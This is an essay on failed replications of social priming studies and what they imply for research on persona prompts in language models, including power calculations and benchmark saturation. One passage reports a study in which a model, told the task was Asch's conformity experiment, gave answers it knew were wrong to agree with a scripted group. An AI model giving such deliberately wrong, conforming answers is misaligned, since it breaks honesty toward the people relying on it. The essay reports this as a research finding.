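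Other researchers had missed the effect before Doyen and colleagues did. According to *Elderly Priming*, a Dutch team compared old-age words with neutral words in 1998 and found effects of only d = 0.25 and d = 0.29, neither of them significant. The team suggested that a judgment task between the words and the walk had removed most of the effect, and presented a different, significant contrast as its main result. In 2002 another team found slower walking only among people high in self-consciousness. Such results were published as discoveries about when priming works, and Bargh later cited them as support.

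The record includes at least one clear success, a 2011 study with d = 0.70. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists two repeats of the 1996 study and classifies both as failures. The original pair of significant results is itself surprising. *Elderly Priming* gives a bias-corrected estimate of d = 0.42. If that was the true effect, an experiment with 30 people had about a 20% chance of reaching significance, and two in a row had about a 4% chance.

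### Professors and hooligans

The professor study had a better test, because one of its original authors, Dijksterhuis, helped design the replication. In the 1998 experiment, people primed with intelligence answered 55.6% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 42.5% for people primed with stupidity. The gap was about 13 percentage points, or 2.6 questions out of 20. Nine experiments by other researchers failed to find the effect in 2013. Dijksterhuis objected that their procedures differed from his, and later volunteered to develop a protocol that other laboratories could follow.

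Before the new project started, the original authors and a colleague ran the study twice more to check the procedure. O'Donnell and colleagues report that the overall difference shrank to 2.5 points in one run and 2.1 in the other, but that men showed gaps of 9.3 and 7.6 points while women showed almost none. This seemed to show that priming works mainly on men, although the two runs included only 37 and 59 men.

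The new study was a registered replication report, in which many laboratories follow a protocol that the researchers and a journal editor have fixed before anyone collects data. Dijksterhuis reviewed the protocol and the 30 trivia questions. Programmers wrote the analysis code in advance, using simulated data. Because of the apparent sex difference, each laboratory had to supply at least 25 men and 25 women for each of the two primes. Forty laboratories took part, and 23 met every requirement. Those 23 supplied usable data from 4,493 participants.

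The participants who imagined being a professor scored 0.14 percentage points higher than those who imagined being a hooligan, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.71 to 1.00. That is about one twenty-fifth of a question on a 30-question test. The difference was 0.01 points for men and 0.02 for women. Results from individual laboratories ranged from almost 5 points in favour of the hooligan group to just over 4 in favour of the professor group. Only two laboratories had confidence intervals that excluded zero, and in both the hooligan group did better. With all 40 laboratories included, the hooligan group scored 0.02 points higher.

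One subgroup did show an effect. Nearly two-thirds of the participants told the researchers afterwards that the writing task and the quiz could be linked. Many had probably heard of professor priming in a psychology course. When O'Donnell and colleagues excluded everyone who suspected a link or thought the writing had affected their score, the professor group led by 2.32 points, with an interval that excluded zero. A defender of priming could argue that it still works on people who don't suspect it.

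Two results give good reason to doubt this. First, the earlier sex difference did not reappear in the subgroup. In an analysis that excluded only participants who suspected a link, women showed the larger effect this time, at 2.70 points against 1.76 for men. Second, the overall effect in that analysis fell from 2.07 to 1.24 points when the researchers added the other 17 laboratories, and its interval then included zero.

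The exclusions also partly undid the random assignment. People answered the questions about suspicion after writing as a professor or a hooligan, and the stricter rule kept 29% of the professor group but 39% of the hooligan group. The two remaining groups may therefore have differed in other ways, including how much trivia they knew.

O'Donnell and colleagues compared people who thought about professors with people who thought about hooligans, without a neutral group. If the professor group had scored higher, they could not have said whether thinking about professors helps or thinking about hooligans hurts. A persona study with the same design would compare a world-class expert persona with a four-year-old persona, and it would often find a difference even if the expert persona had no effect.

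### Seventy close replications

Two famous failures could be bad luck, so Mac Giolla and colleagues collected all the close replications of social priming studies that they could find. They preferred this to pooling the whole published literature because a meta-analysis of biased studies is also biased. They found 70 replications of 49 findings, with about 30,000 participants in total, compared with about 3,000 in the original studies.

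Only 12 of the 70 replications (17%) found a significant effect in the original direction, and all 12 had an author of the original study on the team. The effect was smaller than in the original study in 94% of the replications. That alone would not be alarming, because journals favour significant results, so published estimates of even real effects tend to be too high.

| | With an original author | Without |
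|---|---|---|
| Replications | 18 | 52 |
| Significant in the original direction | 12 | 0 |
| Average effect (d) | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.23 to 0.58 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

The averages depend slightly on the statistical model, but the contrast remains: another method of estimating the variation between studies gave 0.28 and 0.003. Zero successes in 52 attempts would be unsurprising if the effects don't exist. Each attempt would then have a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in the original direction, and all 52 would fail to do so about one time in four.

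If the original researchers succeeded because of a skill that others lack, that skill would have to be very rare, since Mac Giolla and colleagues point out that more than 160 researchers worked on the independent replications. The successful replications were also smaller, with a median of 60 participants against 132 for the unsuccessful ones. Only one of the 27 preregistered replications, in which researchers filed a plan before collecting data, succeeded, compared with 11 of the other 43. Skilled experimenters should do better with more participants and no worse when they preregister. Chance, flexible analysis and selective publication would produce the pattern found. But the review can't completely separate these explanations, because replications by original authors may also differ from independent ones in size and preregistration.

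Bargh seems to have understood the problem. When a journalist asked why he didn't rerun the walking study with better safeguards, he replied, "I don't think anyone would believe me."

### The hidden-moderator defence

A more serious defense of priming than superior skill was that the failed replications might have differed from the originals in some hidden moderator. Cesario (2014), in *Priming, Replication, and the Hardest Science*, argued that psychologists should expect priming to be highly sensitive to the details of the experiment and the people in it, and that it is a mistake to look for primes that work on anyone, anywhere. He thought theory could eventually predict this variation but conceded that existing theories did not specify it precisely enough.

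Stroebe and Strack (2014), in *The Alleged Crisis and the Illusion of Exact Replication*, explained how repeating a procedure exactly can test something different from the original experiment. In 1959 two psychologists embarrassed female students by having them read obscene words aloud. The same words might only amuse students today, in which case repeating the procedure would no longer test the effects of embarrassment. Similarly, the French versions of the old-age words may have had different associations in Belgium, or slowness may have dropped out of the stereotype of old people as people stayed active for longer. Doyen and colleagues had checked that their words brought old people to mind, but they had not checked whether the words also brought slow walking to mind.

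Stroebe and Strack therefore wanted a manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether the prime had activated the intended idea. For example, an experimenter could test whether people recognised words related to intelligence more quickly after the professor prime. They argued that a failed replication is uninformative without this check.

This is a fair point about any single failed replication, but it is harder to accept as a defence of the original findings, because the same uncertainty applies to them. Bargh and colleagues had not tested whether their words activated the idea of slow walking either. Zwaan (2014) mocked this double standard with a story about someone who rolls a 20 and reports it as a finding. When a second person rolls an 11, the first replies that unknown factors must have changed and that the 20 is still an important discovery.

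Simons replied to the defenders in *The Value of Direct Replication* (2014) that if an effect is reliable, any competent researcher who uses the same procedure and enough participants should be able to obtain it. He argued that only direct replication by several laboratories can verify that an effect is reliable. In his view, a team that repeats its own result provides initial evidence, but an effect that only one team can produce, under conditions it cannot specify, adds little to knowledge.

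By 2024 the defence was also harder to believe because, as Mac Giolla and colleagues put it, some hidden moderator would have had to cancel the effect in each of the 52 independent replications.

### Making the defence testable

A claim about a moderator becomes testable once its defenders name the condition and say what they expect with and without it. Lakens, in *Replication Studies*, recommends that the original researchers state in their own paper the contexts in which they expect the effect to replicate. Only a failure within those contexts then counts against the claim, and the researchers can't change the contexts afterwards.

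The next step is to vary the condition, or at least measure it, in a study large enough to detect the predicted difference. Doyen and colleagues varied what experimenters expected and found that this mattered. The idea that professor priming works only on men also got such a test. The original authors' two small runs had suggested it, and the protocol specified the comparison in advance. More than 1,800 men took part, and the predicted difference did not appear.

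Researchers can look for signs of a moderator without knowing what it is. If some condition produces an effect in one laboratory but not in another, results should vary between laboratories by more than sampling error would produce. In the main analysis of the professor replication, the variation was not significantly greater than chance (p = .17). With all 40 laboratories included, it was slightly greater than chance (p = .04), so some real differences are possible, but the average effect was still zero. Among the 52 independent replications that Mac Giolla and colleagues collected, sampling error could account for nearly all the variation.

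If every failed replication lacked the crucial condition, as a defender could still argue, then nobody outside the original teams knows how to produce the effect. For a reader who wants to use it, that is much the same as having no effect.

### Where persona research resembles priming

Early persona studies were also small, but in the number of questions and models rather than people. For instance, the algebra gain that Kong and colleagues found for role-play rested on 26 answers from a single model, and they had compared several wordings of the prompt on the same questions. The gain is open to the same doubt as the walking result, because a small test and some freedom in how to run it can make a modest effect, or none, look large.

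The claims in both fields were appealing for similar reasons. A few words seemed to improve the performance of a person or model that had learned nothing new. Both fields also produced headline numbers that were easy to repeat, such as the 13% for priming with professors, or the gain of at least 20% that Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 and later abandoned.

Null results on personas have also prompted explanations that narrow the original claim. Perhaps personas helped the models of 2023 but not their successors, or perhaps Gemini 2.0 Flash, unlike other models, responds to expert roles. Either could be true, but until someone tests them on new data, neither is better supported than the suggestion that Belgians no longer associate old age with slowness.

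Persona researchers, however, have tested some of their moderators quickly. Basil and colleagues checked whether the expert has to match the subject, and Zheng and colleagues checked whether a program can choose the right role for each question. Neither test restored support for the claim. Zheng and colleagues also overturned their own positive result. Of the 70 close replications of priming studies, by contrast, the only successful ones had an original author on the team.

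### Where the comparison breaks down

The failure of social priming doesn't make every persona effect unlikely, because the proposed mechanisms differ. Bargh and colleagues claimed that words could change people's behaviour without people noticing the influence. Stroebe and Strack add that people who notice it may correct for it, so a subtle prime may work better than a blatant one. A persona prompt is an explicit instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. A user who writes "You are a pirate" wants the model to play the part, whereas a priming result is an artefact if participants guessed the hypothesis and played along.

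The professor study is closer to persona prompting than the walking study is, because participants knew they were supposed to imagine being professors. Only the connection with the quiz was hidden. The null result therefore bears on one assumption behind expert personas, that taking on an expert's identity helps someone use their knowledge better. It made no detectable difference for people, at least with five minutes of writing and a trivia quiz. That is a reason for caution about models, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a model may use a description of an expert differently from a student.

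Persona studies also have something like the manipulation check that Stroebe and Strack found missing, because low-knowledge personas often reduced accuracy. When an expert persona makes no difference to the same model on the same questions, defenders of expert personas can't easily argue that the model failed to process the prompt. The results presumably differ because pretending to know less than you do is easier than pretending to know more.

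Stroebe and Strack's own argument gives a reason to replicate persona studies exactly. They distinguish basic research, where a procedure matters only as a test of a theory, from research on a treatment such as a drug, where people need to know whether that specific treatment works. For treatments, they recommend repeating the procedure exactly. A recommended prompt is much more like a drug than a test of a theory, so their main objection to exact replication hardly applies to it.

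Exact repetition is also far easier with a model. Researchers can't retest the Dutch students of 1998 as they were then, and O'Donnell and colleagues acknowledge that the public image of professors and hooligans may have changed since. But anyone with a copy of a model's weights (its parameters) can run the same model years later. The experimenter can also give it each question with and without the persona, starting fresh each time, whereas a person's first attempt at a trivia quiz can affect the second.

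If an experimenter switches randomness off and repeats the test with the same questions, the model should give almost the same answers, so a lucky gain will reappear. Human studies mostly avoid this problem. Such a rerun can expose a mistake in the code or the report, but the experimenter needs new questions to show that the gain was more than an accident of the original ones.

This advantage also lasts only as long as the model is available. Companies keep the weights of many leading models private and withdraw older versions from service. Once a company withdraws such a model, outsiders can no longer check whether a finding held on it, and the claim becomes as hard to test as one about students in the 1990s. Researchers can avoid the problem by including models with downloadable weights, such as the Llama and Qwen models that Zheng and colleagues used, but they still need enough computing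 power or a reliable host. Bose (2026) dropped one downloadable model from *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, a study of psychology experiments on models, because the hosting service kept limiting his requests.

### Models that have read the experiments

Stroebe and Strack suspected that some students in the failed replications of the professor study knew the original from their textbooks. This worry is much greater with language models, because their training text probably includes the famous experiments, the expected results and the arguments that followed. A model may then produce a well-known effect because the prompt resembles an experiment in that text.

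Bose tested this by running each of several classic experiments with two prompts, one that named the experiment and one that presented the same task as routine. He also compared the textbook version with one built on invented material, which was less likely to be in a model's training data.

One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which people judged which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the real participants went along with the actors. Bose's version gives a model five scripted wrong answers before it answers. The main model was gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. It never conformed when the prompt described a routine task, but it conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment. Some of its replies contained the correct answer and then a statement that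 it would follow the group anyway. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed under either prompt.

A persona changed the results for the larger Llama model. Bose told it that it was warm and cooperative and valued group harmony highly, and he also named the experiment. It then conformed in 46.2% of trials with Asch's lines, but in only 3.8% when strings of made-up symbols replaced the lines, as would be expected if the model was recalling the experiment. A researcher who had tested only the lines might have concluded that agreeable personas make this model conform as people do. With the same persona and the experiment named, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7% of trials with the lines and still did so in 85.8% with the symbols. Bose warns that ability may explain part of this contrast between the models, because Llama models working alone got up to 10% of the symbol questions wrong and gpt-oss-120B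 almost none.

Recall doesn't explain all of his results. In another experiment, the model chose between a certain outcome and a gamble, described either as gains or as losses. People tend to prefer the certain outcome when they read about gains. gpt-oss-120B showed this pattern strongly when the prompt named the experiment and barely at all when it didn't. But the effect was larger with an invented scenario than with the textbook one, and if the model were recalling the published numbers, it should have been smaller. In a test of the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, naming the experiment made no difference.

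Bose cautions that the words "conformity experiment" may prompt a model to conform even if it has never read about Asch. He suggests giving a model the wrong label, such as the name of a different experiment, to see whether its behaviour follows the label or the task. His personas have the same weakness, since a model told to value group harmony has practically been told to agree. In an experiment on returning favours, the agreeable persona always complied with a costly request and the disagreeable one almost never did, with or without a prior favour, so the experiment could not show whether favours affect compliance.

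Bose did not test expert personas or knowledge questions, so his results bear only indirectly on the dispute over accuracy. A model trained on studies of persona prompting could easily imitate a toddler's blunders or a professor's tone, because its training text contains many examples of both. But knowing that experts are supposed to do better doesn't give it the right answer. Familiarity with the literature is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the low-knowledge results, and results from personas meant to change behaviour, than to doubt a measured gain in accuracy.

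## Small effects and sampling error

Two studies of the same persona can report opposite effects even if neither contains a mistake, because each tests only a limited number of questions. Suppose an expert persona raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 72%, averaged over all the graduate-level science questions that someone might write. A benchmark contains only a sample of those questions, so one benchmark may happen to include more questions on which the persona helps, and another more on which it does harm.

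### The standard error of a difference

The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the results an experimenter would get by repeating the study many times with fresh questions. These results usually follow a bell curve, so about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Miller (2024) set out the formulas for language model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

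Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If accuracy is p, the scores have a variance (the square of their standard deviation) of p(1 − p), and their average over n questions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If the experimenter tests the persona on one set of n questions and the baseline on another, the two variances add up:

SE (unpaired) = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If accuracy is about 70% under both prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 198) = 0.046, or 4.6 points. The true effect of two points is less than half of that.

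Persona studies normally use the same questions for both prompts. A hard question then lowers both scores, and its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference. (Olea and colleagues lost this advantage by drawing a separate sample for each prompt.) To see how much pairing helps, give each question +1 if the persona corrected the answer, −1 if it spoiled a right answer, and 0 if nothing changed. Let b be the share of questions corrected and c the share spoiled. The persona's effect is b − c. The squares of +1 and −1 are both 1, so the average squared change is b + c, and the variance is b + c − (b − c)². For a two-point effect the last term is only 0.0004, so the variance per question is roughly the share of questions whose correctness changes:

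SE (paired) ≈ √[(b + c)/n]

If 10% of the 198 answers change, or about 20, the standard error is √(0.10/198) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. A true effect of two points then means that the persona corrects 12 answers and spoils 8 on average. A study like this has about a 16% chance of recording a loss and a 6% chance of recording no difference. Two such studies, each with its own 198 questions, will therefore find effects with opposite signs about one time in four.

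The 10% is an assumption. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the variance of a paired difference between two models with accuracy p is usually close to p(1 − p). At 70% accuracy, that corresponds to 21% of answers changing. One model's answers with and without an extra sentence should normally match more often than two different models' answers do, but the average score is a poor guide to how often they match. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave models about 5,000 questions under 48 combinations of prompt format and randomness setting. For a given persona, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B differed by about one point on average between two combinations, but of the questions it got right in at least one combination, it got only 42% right in all 48.

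### How large an effect a test can detect

Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of results to reach that threshold, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 standard errors in all. If 10% of answers change, 2.8 standard errors is about 6.3 percentage points with 198 questions and about 1.8 with the 2,410 questions that Zheng and colleagues used.

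| Share of answers that change | Standard error, 198 questions | Detectable effect, 198 questions | Standard error, 2,410 questions | Detectable effect, 2,410 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 8.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 42% | 4.6 | 12.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

The last row is equivalent to an unpaired comparison. If the answers under the two prompts were unrelated, 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of them would differ, and pairing would not help.

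Halving the difference a study aims to detect quadruples the number of questions it needs. When 10% of answers change, detecting a two-point difference takes about 2,000 questions, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 8,000. *evalci*, a software library released in 2026, does this calculation for any chosen difference.

These formulas rely on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation when few answers change. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), an experiment on personas in code generation, uses McNemar's exact test instead. This test ignores the questions on which both prompts did equally well and treats each of the others as a coin toss. With 20 changed answers, a split of 15 to 5 is significant (p = .04), but 14 to 6 is not (p = .12). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a similar problem with error bars on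 single scores. In their simulations with 100 questions, error bars meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

### Repeated runs and new questions

Wang uses the term prediction noise for the variation in a model's answers to the same question, and data noise for the variation that comes from which questions the benchmark contains. Running every question several times reduces only the prediction noise. If the model's answers are equally variable under both prompts, Miller's formula for a paired comparison becomes

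SE = √[(ω² + 2σ²/K) / n]

where K is the number of runs per question under each prompt. σ² is the variance from sampling an answer, and dividing it by K shrinks it. ω² is the variation in the persona's effect from one question to the next, and K does not touch it.

In the same example, suppose 6% of answers would change between two runs of the same prompt. Then prediction noise accounts for 0.06 of the variance of 0.10, and data noise accounts for the other 0.04.

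| Design | Standard error (points) | Effect detectable with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 198 questions, 1 run each | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| 198 questions, 25 runs each | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 198 questions, unlimited runs | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 792 questions, 1 run each | 1.1 | 3.1 |

The 25 runs require 4,950 answers per prompt and are still less informative than 792 answers to different questions.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much repeated runs help. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times under each of two prompts. They calculated that unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval for the median model's score by 14%, and for any model's by at most 23%. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so more runs would have had little variation to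 average out. Wang, however, found that when two models are compared on the same problems, the variation between runs usually adds more noise than the choice of problems. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must typically differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

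The two findings are compatible, because the 14% concerns single scores. A single score includes all the variation in question difficulty. Pairing removes most of that variation, so prediction noise makes up more of what remains. In the example above, unlimited runs would narrow the interval for a single score by only 7%, but the interval for the persona's effect by 37%. Zhou, Wen and colleagues also used a low randomness setting, which leaves less prediction noise to remove. With 99 problems, they still could not reliably detect a difference between prompts of less than about five points.

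The most common mistake with repeated runs is to count every answer as an independent observation. Basil and colleagues collected 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA Diamond, but from only 198 questions. If each answer had come from a different question, the 95% interval for a persona's effect would extend at most two points either side of the estimate. Because there were so few questions, the interval they report for the young child persona on Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 2.9 to 16.4 points, nearly seven points either side. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

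Small differences between runs can also give false confidence. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), a study of what happens inside models as they reason, repeated each benchmark eight times, found a standard deviation of under two points on GPQA, and concluded that its larger gains were statistically reliable. They may be reliable for those questions, but eight runs on the same questions can't show how much the gains would change on others. A better method can also lose on a given run, even when the questions are the same. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which ran each method 30 times, the best reasoning strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs.

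Switching off the model's randomness, as Vaugrante and colleagues did in their replication of ExpertPrompting, does not help either. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering one question correctly and a 40% chance on another. With randomness off, it will always get the first right and the second wrong. Repeated runs now agree, but the gap between the questions has grown from 20 percentage points to 100, and more runs will not average it out. Miller therefore advises against changing this setting just to reduce noise.

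### Why significant results from small tests are too large

With a standard error of 2.2 points, a result must reach about 4.4 points to be significant. If the true effect is two points, every significant gain is more than twice that size. The 30-person walking experiments had the same problem, because no observed effect below about d = 0.75 could have reached significance.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, showed how to calculate the size of this exaggeration. For a true effect D and a standard error s,

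power = Φ(D/s − 1.96) + Φ(−D/s − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The first term is the chance of a significant result in the right direction, and the second is the chance of one in the wrong direction. In the example, D/s is 2/2.25 = 0.89, so the power is 0.142 + 0.002, or about 14%. The average significant result follows from cutting away the part of the bell curve between −4.4 and 4.4 points and averaging the sizes of the results that remain. The table gives the outcome for several true effects, again with 10% of answers changing.

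| True effect (points) | Questions | Power | Average size of a significant result (points) | Share of significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 7% | 5.4 | 11% |
| 2 | 198 | 14% | 5.5 | 2% |
| 6.3 | 198 | 80% | 7.1 | almost none |
| 1 | 2,410 | 34% | 1.7 | almost none |
| 2 | 2,410 | 87% | 2.2 | almost none |

With 198 questions, true effects of one point and two points both lead to reported effects of about five and a half points when only significant results are reported. A reader who sees only those results can hardly tell whether the true effect is one point or two.

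Gelman and Carlin applied the method to a survey that reported a 17-point difference in voting preference between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. They assumed the true difference was at most two points, because few voters change their minds during a campaign. With a true difference of two points, the study's power would be 6%, and a significant result would be nearly ten times the true difference on average and have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

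These calculations depend on the assumed true effect, which has to come from outside the study. An inflated estimate from the study itself would make its power look higher than it is. Lakens (2025) points out that Gelman now sees the calculations as mainly rhetorical and would not use them in practice, although the 2014 paper recommended them to researchers. The arithmetic still holds if the assumed effect is reasonable.

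Other studies suggest that expert personas have an effect of around one or two points on ordinary questions. The confidence interval for the engineer persona's 8.9-point gain on Gemini 2.0 Flash implies a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a gain had to be at least about six points to be significant. If the true effect was two points, significant results from this test would average about seven. The persona may well have helped that model, but 8.9 points is probably an overestimate.

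### What a null result rules out

Suppose one team tests a persona on 198 questions and reports a significant gain of 5 points, while another uses 198 different questions and reports a non-significant gain of 1 point. Their conclusions would appear to conflict, but the gains differ by only 4 points. If each gain has a standard error of 2.2 points, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 2.2, or about 3.1 points. Chance could easily produce a gap this large even if both teams measured the same effect.

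The confidence interval is more informative than the word "significant". The second team's interval runs from about −3.4 to 5.4 points, which includes both no effect and a gain that many users would want. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how models use stored memories, is a good example of how to report such a result. It gives a non-significant difference of 0.009 on 172 items, calculates that the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033, and estimates that it would have needed 10 to 15 times as many items. It therefore leaves open whether the effect is absent or just small. To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude every effect large enough to matter.

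The null results on expert personas differ in how large an effect they rule out. In the replication of ExpertPrompting, the gain of 1 point and the test statistic imply an interval from about −0.6 to 2.6 points. This interval is approximate because the test did not account for the pairing of questions, which would narrow it, or for six models answering the same 750 tasks, which could widen it. The results from GPQA Diamond are weaker evidence than the total of 4,950 answers suggests. At the precision of the young child comparison, a persona's true effect would have to be nearly ten points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Null results from several models are stronger evidence than a null result from one, but all six models answered the same 198 questions.

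The test of 162 roles had many more questions. However, Zheng and colleagues describe a regression that accounts for differences between models, and they don't mention differences between questions. If the regression did not pair results by question, the smallest effect that a single comparison on one model could reliably detect would be 3.7 points, rather than 1.8 with pairing. Combining results across models and prompt wordings would make smaller effects detectable. The study is good evidence against a general gain of several points, but much weaker evidence against a gain of one point.

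Sampling error can explain most disagreements of a few points between persona studies, but not the 60-point gain from role-play on Last Letter.

### When the model already knows the answers

A persona can't raise accuracy on questions that the model already answers correctly. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, which lists scores up to September 2026, gives the top model 95.45%, or 9 wrong answers out of 198. Even if a persona changed none of the 189 correct answers, it would have to correct at least six of the nine wrong ones for the gain to be significant on an exact test. The test could detect harm much more easily than benefit, because the persona could make the model get any of the 189 wrong. If the answer key is wrong for some of the nine questions, the persona could correct even fewer.

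Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models for this reason. MMLU, the source of the questions used to test the 162 roles, has the same problem. Frontier models now routinely score above 90% on it, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores are too close to tell apart. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were saturated. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, and keeping the test questions private did little to prevent it.

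A real effect can fail to replicate on a model that already scores near the maximum. An earlier study found that GPT-3.5 solved more grade-school mathematics problems when several copies of the model debated their answers. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) repeated the procedure on 100 of these problems with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 91% and 93% before debate. Debate changed their scores by less than a point. This shows that debate is of little use to those models on those problems. The original gain may still have been real, because GPT-3.5 had many more errors to correct.

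Whether a benchmark is too easy depends on the model. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists GPQA scores of 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An expert persona could still show a benefit on the smaller model, but that result would be weak evidence about the larger one. To test the larger model, researchers would need harder questions, and enough of them to detect an effect of one or two percentage points.

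## Sensitivity to wording, irrelevant details and model

Sampling error can make persona studies disagree even when they test the same persona, but few do. One team writes "You are a mathematician", another asks for a world-class expert, and they often use different models too. If changing the wording or model can move results by several points, these differences could explain much of the disagreement.

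### Expert personas in nine models

Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran the broadest test of these choices. They used nine models with downloadable weights and 2 to 72 billion parameters, in three sizes each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions with known answers on general knowledge, professional subjects, logic and mathematics.

They also stated in advance what a good persona ought to do. An expert persona should never make a model worse at its own subject, so they measured its expertise advantage. If M(p, T) is accuracy on task T with persona p, and M(∅, T) is accuracy with no persona, then

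Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

An irrelevant detail, such as a name, should change nothing. Their measure of robustness is the advantage of the worst persona in a set of irrelevant ones, and its ideal value is zero:

Rob(T) = lowest Adv(p, T) among the irrelevant personas

Relevant details should matter in the expected order, so that a persona with a college education beats one with only primary school. The researchers called this fidelity and measured it with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of personas:

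Fid = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Six levels of education make 15 pairs. If 12 pairs come out in the expected order and 3 in the reverse order, fidelity is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6.

Some of the expert personas, such as "You are an expert in biology", were fixed for a whole task. Gemma-2-27B wrote the others separately for each question, at three levels of specialisation. For a question about what elephants think of humans, the three personas could be experts in biology, zoology and elephants.

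Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best. Personas written for the question never significantly harmed it at any level of specialisation, and those at the middle level significantly helped it in 37% of tasks. With the most specialised experts, Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse in 22% of tasks and better in half as many.

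These success rates count every non-significant result as a success. The average task had about 800 questions. If a persona changes 10% of the answers, a test of that size can reliably detect a drop in accuracy only if it is about three points or more, so some of the "harmless" personas may have lowered accuracy by a point or two.

In a regression across all models and tasks, the question-specific experts produced significant average gains at the two narrower levels. Broad experts and the fixed one-line experts also had positive average effects, but these were not significant. The researchers then estimated the effect of each added level of a relevant attribute.

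| Attribute | Levels | Gain per level (points) | Implied gain from lowest to highest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 6, from uneducated to graduate | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Match between expertise and task | 3, from unrelated to exact | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Specialisation | 3, from broad to niche | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The last column assumes equal steps, which isn't quite right for education, because the graduate persona did not follow the expected order. All three trends were statistically significant, but the effect of matching the expert to the subject is tiny. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.4 points in a single model would take about 49,000 questions if 10% of the answers changed. Basil and colleagues used only 198 questions, so it is unsurprising that they saw no benefit from matching.

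The gain from specialisation may come from hints about the task rather than from the persona's identity. Gemma-2-27B was given each question before it wrote the personas, and the examples it had to imitate contain such hints. For a problem about the cost of yogurt, the narrowest example is an expert "in division and multiplication", which names the operations needed. Another task requires the model to answer from a passage in which someone has replaced the correct name with a false one. For that task, the narrowest example is an expert in applying information from such passages, "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". This persona includes instructions for doing the task, much as the physicist persona in ExpertPrompting included an outline of the answer.

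### Names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested twelve names and six favourite colours as irrelevant details. By their robustness measure, these details significantly changed accuracy in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail. The largest drop was almost 30 points.

Part of this follows from choosing the worst persona. Suppose no name has any effect on average, but each one changes 10% of the answers on a task with 800 questions, correcting as many as it spoils. Each measured effect then has a standard error of 1.1 points. Some of the twelve names will have negative measured effects by chance, and the robustness measure uses the lowest. The table shows what to expect from this selection alone. Its last row allows for all the personas sharing one baseline, which means an unusually high baseline score makes every name look worse.

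| Relation between the errors | Average worst name of 12 (points) | Chance that it looks significantly harmful | Average worst colour of 6 (points) | Chance that it looks significantly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −1.8 | 26% | −1.4 | 14% |
| Half of the variance from the shared baseline | −1.3 | 16% | −1.0 | 10% |

The researchers mention no correction for picking the worst case. Their lowest figure, 14% of tasks for colours in Qwen2.5-3B, is about what noise would produce. Their highest, 59%, is far above that and occurred with colours in Llama-3.1-70B and names in Llama-3.1-8B, so at least some models react to details irrelevant to the task.

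The regression avoids this problem because it estimates the average effect of names and colours, not the worst. That average was also significantly negative. Baseline scores that were high by chance are unlikely to explain this, since the analysis covers 243 combinations of model and task, each with its own baseline. The evidence that irrelevant details do some harm is fairly good. But the regression doesn't show that a 30-point drop is typical, since that was the largest drop in more than 4,000 comparisons.

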